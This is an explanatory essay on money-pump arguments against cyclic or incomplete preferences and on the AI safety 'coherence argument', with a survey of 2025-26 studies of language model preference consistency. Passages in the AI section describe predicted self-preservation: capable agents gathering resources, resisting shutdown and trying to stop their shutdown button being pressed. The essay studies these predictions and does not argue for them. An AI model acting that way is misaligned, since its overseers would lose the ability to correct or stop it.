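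A myopic agent would not fall for this pump, because she would see the first offer as paying £1 for nothing. The original pump works on myopic agents but fails against those with foresight. Gustafsson can accept that each pump works only on some agents, because he holds that being rational is not a matter of luck. On his view, if some possible situation, however unlikely, would force people with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

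Cathy might still object that she would never choose *g* less £1 from the full menu, and so should refuse any offer that leads there. Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses lotteries. Suppose she owns a ticket that will turn into *f*, *g* or *h* with equal probability. The trader offers to leave her alone for £1. If she refuses, the trader waits to see which act she gets, then offers to swap it for the one she prefers to it, for £2. She would accept, since the trade scores +0.36 even at £2. Refusing therefore gives her an equal chance of each act less £2, while paying gives her the same chances less only £1. She would choose neither lottery from the full menu, so her objection cannot help her decide between them, and paying £1 is cheaper.

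### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

Although he devised the pump with the persistent trader, Rabinowicz does not think that it proves cyclic preferences irrational. People can have good grounds for attitudes that cost them money. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her into giving a certain claim a probability of only ½, when the evidence would still support ¾. A bookmaker sells her two bets that are fair by her present beliefs:

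- For £1, she gets £5 if the brainwashing happens.
- For £15, she gets £20 if the claim is true, with a refund if the brainwashing does not happen.

If it does happen, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for £10, a price Ann will then consider fair, so she gains £4 on the first bet and loses £5 on the second. If it doesn't happen, she loses the £1 she paid for the first bet. She loses £1 either way, but she was right to distrust her future beliefs.

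Rabinowicz admits that this differs from the money pump, because Cathy expects her preferences to stay as they are, so he gives another example. A wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. If each can trade their common property without the other's consent, a trader can take them from *x* to *y* to *z* and back to *x*, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that one person who decides at different times is in much the same position, so each decision can be rational even if the series is self-defeating.

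However, the couple lose money because they disagree, whereas Cathy has the same preferences throughout. Gustafsson accepts that paying £1 at the first offer seems rational given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. Ann's case still shows that a sure loss does not always indicate irrationality, so the argument against Cathy also needs some reason to think that she lacks good grounds for her cyclic preferences.

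### Sticking to a plan

Cathy could escape if she decided at the start to refuse every offer and then did so. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice and defends it as a better policy than backward induction. In the Upfront Money Pump, the third offer is the difficult one for a resolute Cathy, because she has to refuse *f* although she prefers it to *g*.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she might do this and rejects them all. If she simply acts against her preference, she acts against everything she cares about, since her preferences are supposed to include all of it. If her preferences change when she adopts the plan, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. If she keeps to a plan only when she does not prefer to depart from it, she will take *f*.

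Adopting the plan might instead make her unable to accept later offers. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option to the original problem, and that the option could be made too costly to choose. Rabinowicz doubts that resolute agents generally change the problem, because they still decide at each step and could depart from the plan. But he regards resoluteness as a useful ability that people have to varying degrees, not as a requirement of rationality.

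The remaining two accounts appeal to a desire to be steadfast. Gustafsson counts any such desire among Cathy's ordinary preferences, so at the third offer she compares "*g*, having kept to my plan" with "*f*, having broken it". He argues that caring about this difference is irrational, since having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. He thinks caring about whether one is being pumped is also irrational, because the chance to keep the original act for free is a sunk cost.

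In 1991, Sugden examined resolute choice through a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you $1 million on Monday night if a reliable panel of psychologists finds that you intend to drink a toxin on Tuesday. The toxin causes a day of severe nausea, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it.

Rachael wants only the best outcome. She knows on Monday that she would have nothing to gain by drinking on Tuesday, so she cannot form the intention to drink. She can see that being resolute would lead to a better outcome, but she can't adopt the policy for that reason, because the same reason would later lead her to break her resolution. Cathy has the same problem if she plans to refuse *f* only to get a better result, once *f* is the better result.

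Irene, by contrast, takes a past intention as a reason to act. She wins the money and drinks the toxin. Sugden saw no Humean ground for calling her irrational, because a desire to carry out one's past plans is just another desire. Gustafsson calls this kind of desire irrational, and he acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal theory of rationality.

On the instrumental view, the pump does not show that someone with cyclic preferences is irrational if she cares about keeping to her plans, as Irene does. It is more of a threat to someone like Rachael. But Irene's case does not help defenders of Savage, because "Nausea, having kept a resolution" refers to an earlier choice. It is therefore not a consequence in Savage's sense, and his theorem cannot assign it a utility.

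### Can people avoid pumps without being consistent?

In *On money pumps* (2001), the economist Robin Cubitt and Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and combined it with a requirement they called maximal opportunism. Invulnerability alone is easy to achieve by refusing every trade, but a person who does so misses worthwhile trades that an opportunist would take. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

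Someone could have cyclic preferences and still be safe from the original pump. Suppose Cathy follows the regret rule for each pair, but refuses any trade that would leave her with an act she has owned before and less money than she had then. She would trade *g* for *f* and *f* for *h*, then stop. If each pair were offered alone, her choices would still form a cycle.

Cubitt and Sugden presented two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, restore the standard theory. A person who meets all three conditions chooses according to a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies the sure-thing principle. Since invulnerability and opportunism do not imply any of the consistency assumptions, the danger of being pumped cannot justify the axioms by itself. A defender of the axioms needs an independent argument for the two extra conditions.

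Other arguments based on series of choices also need extra assumptions. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticizes an argument for the expected utility axioms by the economist Peter Hammond and replaces it with a related one that, like the bets against Ann, relies on a sure loss. For those who doubt that sure losses matter, it examines an argument by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and argues that the critical issue there is how to model future choices between options the agent ranks equally.

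Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational does not depend on options that are no longer available, which he calls decision-tree separability. This rules out Cathy's policy of taking into account what she used to own. Gustafsson is not simply assuming that cyclic preferences are irrational, since a myopic person who has them can satisfy separability.

Whether separability is a fair assumption depends on why someone has cyclic preferences. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. This person has no evident reason to care about cups they have already given up, so separability seems reasonable and the money pump is a serious objection to their preferences.

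Cathy's preferences cycle because she cares about what she gives up. If we let her care about the *g* she is rejecting now, it would be odd not to let her care about the *g* she gave up two trades ago. So anyone who finds her regret reasonable has grounds to reject separability in her case. Those who find it unreasonable can object to her cycle on that basis, without the pump.

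## Must a capable AI agent maximize expected utility?

Some AI safety researchers use money pumps to predict how a very capable AI agent would behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who gestured at it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it from 2015. It is known as the coherence argument, and in outline it runs:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any axiom of expected utility theory, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
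2. A sufficiently capable AI agent will not accept such a series.
3. Its preferences will therefore satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. A sufficiently capable AI agent will therefore behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

People who make the argument often add that such an agent would gather resources and resist being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. Bales notes that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than this outline.

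It helps to separate three claims about inconsistent preferences:

- They are irrational.
- They would cost the agent something in some possible situation.
- Training, or the agent's own efforts to improve itself, will remove them in practice.

The coherence argument needs the claims that inconsistency is costly and that it will be removed, but not the claim that it is irrational. Sugden's 1991 arguments are mostly about irrationality, so an AI developer could agree that Cathy's regret is reasonable and still expect training to get rid of it. Sugden and Cubitt later addressed cost by showing that behaviour can be safe from money pumps without satisfying the standard consistency assumptions. Neither the 1991 arguments nor the later work shows what training will do. Bales does not cite Sugden, although he draws on Broome and Gustafsson.

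Gustafsson thinks that even a very unlikely money pump counts against an agent's preferences. But a prediction about AI has to be based on situations that are likely enough to affect how developers build the agent or how it changes itself.

### What the theorems show

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern imply that agents that violate the axioms cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that those agents lose anything. "Dutch book" theorems concern sure losses from bets, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

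The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must maximize expected utility. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

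Defenders of the argument therefore need a money pump for each axiom, and Bales points out that nobody has one for continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. The agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it doesn't face a sure loss, though its choice may look foolish. An AI system that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave this way. Bales suggests that theorists could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

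### How to have gaps and lose nothing

Thornley's main target is completeness. Jane, who could not choose between £10 and a bet even when the £10 rose by a penny, has what he calls a preferential gap.

Suppose an AI agent has Jane's preferences and owns £10.01. A trader offers it the bet for the £10.01 and, if it accepts, offers £10 for the bet. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might make both and lose a penny. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

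| Choice at the first offer | Choice at the second offer | Final holding | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep £10.01 | None | £10.01 | Yes |
| Take the bet | Keep the bet | The bet | Yes |
| Take the bet | Take £10 | £10 | No, because it turned down £10.01 |

The agent does not prefer £10 to the bet, so it can follow the rule without acting against its preferences. The same is true in other cases if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose it has given up *A* and must now choose between *B* and *C*, and the rule forbids *B* because the agent prefers *A* to *B*. The rule would go against its preferences only if it also preferred *B* to *C*. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer *A* to *C* as well, and an agent with foresight would have kept *A*.

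Cathy cannot follow the rule so easily. Once she has swapped *g* for *f*, she would have to refuse *h* because she prefers *g* to *h*, even though she prefers *h* to the *f* she now owns. The rule protects agents with gaps in their preferences without making them act against any preference, but agents with cyclic preferences can follow it only by acting against one, as resolute choice also requires.

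The rule also violates Gustafsson's decision-tree separability, since the agent's answer to the offer of £10 depends on money it no longer has. Separability may be a requirement of rationality. But to predict that AI agents will satisfy it, we would need a reason to think training produces agents that ignore what they turned down, even when remembering it would save them money.

### Pumps offered in reply

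Some defenders of the coherence argument reply that the agent has no reason to refuse a swap between two unranked goods, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. But the rule does give the agent a reason, and after giving up £10.01, it will no longer swap the bet for £10.

They also point to the familiar money pump against cyclic preferences. But an agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle, for example by preferring *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* while being indifferent between *A* and *C*. This agent can be pumped too. Starting with *C*, it pays £1 for *B* and another £1 for *A*, then accepts £1 to go back to *C*. It has lost £1, and it could refuse the last trade only by acting against its preferences.

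If the agent instead has a gap between *A* and *C*, the trader can offer it a choice between them. If it takes *C*, the trader can sell it *B* and then *A* for a penny each. An agent that foresees these trades chooses *A* at the start, because choosing *C* would leave it with *A* minus two pence.

Another reply is that avoiding losses is not impressive by itself, since a rock can't be money-pumped either. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can still want many things and pursue them competently. It would behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximizer if it had only one small gap, but might behave quite differently if it had many. The rule does make it act more like a maximizer over time, because after turning down £10.01, it treats the bet as better than £10. However, an agent with the same preferences and a different history could take the £10.

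Whether capable agents can keep such gaps in their preferences matters for shutting them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines Thornley's 2024 theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on the menu, and that it reasons backwards from later choices. If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed, it will try to prevent the pressing. This conclusion does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two. If gaps need not lead to losses, designers might be able to create them on purpose, but Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

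### Will training remove inconsistency?

Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour. But he rejects the claim that capable AI will avoid every pump. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer *X* to *Y*, Bob and Carol prefer *Y* to *Z*, and Carol and Alice prefer *Z* to *X*. The board's preferences are then cyclic even if each member's are transitive. Companies keep voting, presumably because pumps are rare or because voting has other advantages.

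Being immune to money pumps may not help an AI agent much. To exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, someone would have to know about the cycle and control the goods in it. Someone in that position could often use fraud or threats instead, and those also work on expected utility maximizers. Developers might do better to teach the agent about financial markets than to make it immune to money pumps. Satisfying the axioms exactly across a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable.

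Bales adds that an agent might not want to remove its own cycle. Suppose Cathy could design a successor that ranks *f* above *g* and *g* above *h*, and would therefore pay to swap *h* for *f*. Cathy prefers *h* to *f*, so by her standards the successor would be paying for something worse.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists conditions an agent must meet before it corrects inconsistent preferences. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to care about it, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. It might instead conclude that losing money was good, since it liked every trade that led to the loss.

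The last condition may be easier for AI systems to meet than for people. Dietrich and colleagues' results, discussed earlier, concern people whose reasoning can add attitudes but not remove them. Developers can weaken or remove a model's tendencies directly by retraining it, but they may not have enough reason to remove this one.

Bales ends with the weaker prediction that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often face. This is plausible for preference cycles that real traders could exploit. It is much less clear for gaps in preferences, because an agent that remembers what it turned down can avoid the loss without filling the gap.

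### Does maximizing utility mean having goals?

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, we might learn very little from it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because we can assign the agent's actual history a higher utility than every other history. For example, an agent that only twitches on the ground is a perfect maximizer if it values twitching in exactly that way most.

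Bales applies this to a money pump. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value a different item most at each trade. The same kind of reinterpretation removed Cathy's cycle. If we allow it without limit, learning that an AI agent maximizes utility doesn't rule out any behavior. Bales concludes that we need independent evidence about what the agent is likely to value to make useful predictions.

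Grace accepts Shah's logical point but doubts that agents under pressure to become consistent would end up twitching. She expects them to become less conflicted versions of what they already were. She thinks an agent willing to trade one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also expects more consistent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because inconsistent agents waste effort, like two people with different destinations who keep taking the steering wheel from each other. But she says the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

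This is a good answer to Shah if AI agents already want ordinary things such as money or points. But the agent with the balls can avoid this waste without settling on a rate. If it trades fifteen blue balls for a red one, the rule about rejected options stops it from trading the red one for ten blue ones. Grace's argument therefore gives more reason to expect agents to stop wasting resources than to expect them to rank everything.

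### How consistent are language models?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested the axioms on 23 large language models. They asked each model repeatedly, and in both orders, which of two outcomes it would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". For the largest models, the chance that three sampled outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 percent, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce one a quarter of the time. A single utility scale also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

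Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, thought this test too easy. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. The share of comparisons that passed was:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
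|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is strict, since a single dip from 50 to 48 percent fails all seven versions. Still, the largest model did worse than the middle one, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning helped at every size. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering.

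Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to say, without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model judged seven kinds of violation in 12 sets of questions. The model's majority choices fitted one ranking in 36 of the 60 resulting sets, but it followed that ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only eight. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have a stable ranking.

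These models' answers were far from random. Seven items form 21 pairs, and only about one in 400 possible patterns of answers fits a ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so the low rate of cycles they found may be partly due to the averaging.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation that resembles Bales's company board. They tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the models' inconsistencies, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, as if a different board member answered each time. Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea, since only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture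 of rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young also found inconsistencies in questions about city populations, so the inconsistencies may have little to do with what a model values.

Results also depend on the task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments that differed in return and risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1. But adding a third, plainly worse investment often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, and scores for ignoring it ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

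None of this shows whether the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively models chose, but their prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so Jane would have to pick one too. The test with better and worse versions doesn't settle the matter either, because a model with a gap in its preferences could pass by choosing equally often throughout, or fail by choosing arbitrarily. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), no study had shown that language models can recognize options as incommensurable. In an experiment from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models almost never answered "can't decide" when the preferences described to them left two bundles unranked. That may show a weakness in reasoning about stated preferences, but it is little evidence about the models' own preferences.

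A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly, at least on the writing tasks in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict further choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so they were able to write better.

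In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs more directly. They had models play a game in which the option worth the most points also carried a penalty, such as shutdown, of varying severity. Of 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, only five showed what they considered coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed none. But a model that always takes the points is not inconsistent, since it may give the penalty no weight.

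An agent acting for someone else can also be inconsistent about that person's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a user would pay for each of several flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what change in price would make the user indifferent between two offers. The answers did not fit any single utility function, so an agent that used them to make trades might lose the user's money even if its own preferences were consistent.

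The coherence argument is about more capable agents, so inconsistency in these models doesn't refute it. Consistency wouldn't confirm it either, because a model might learn a stable ranking from its training text without losing anything to a trader. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, which shows that developers can install preferences deliberately. According to the coherence argument, coherent preferences will emerge even if nobody aims for them. To test that, researchers could train agents among traders who exploit both cycles and gaps in the agents' preferences, then check whether the agents come to rank all their options or just learn to remember what they turned down.
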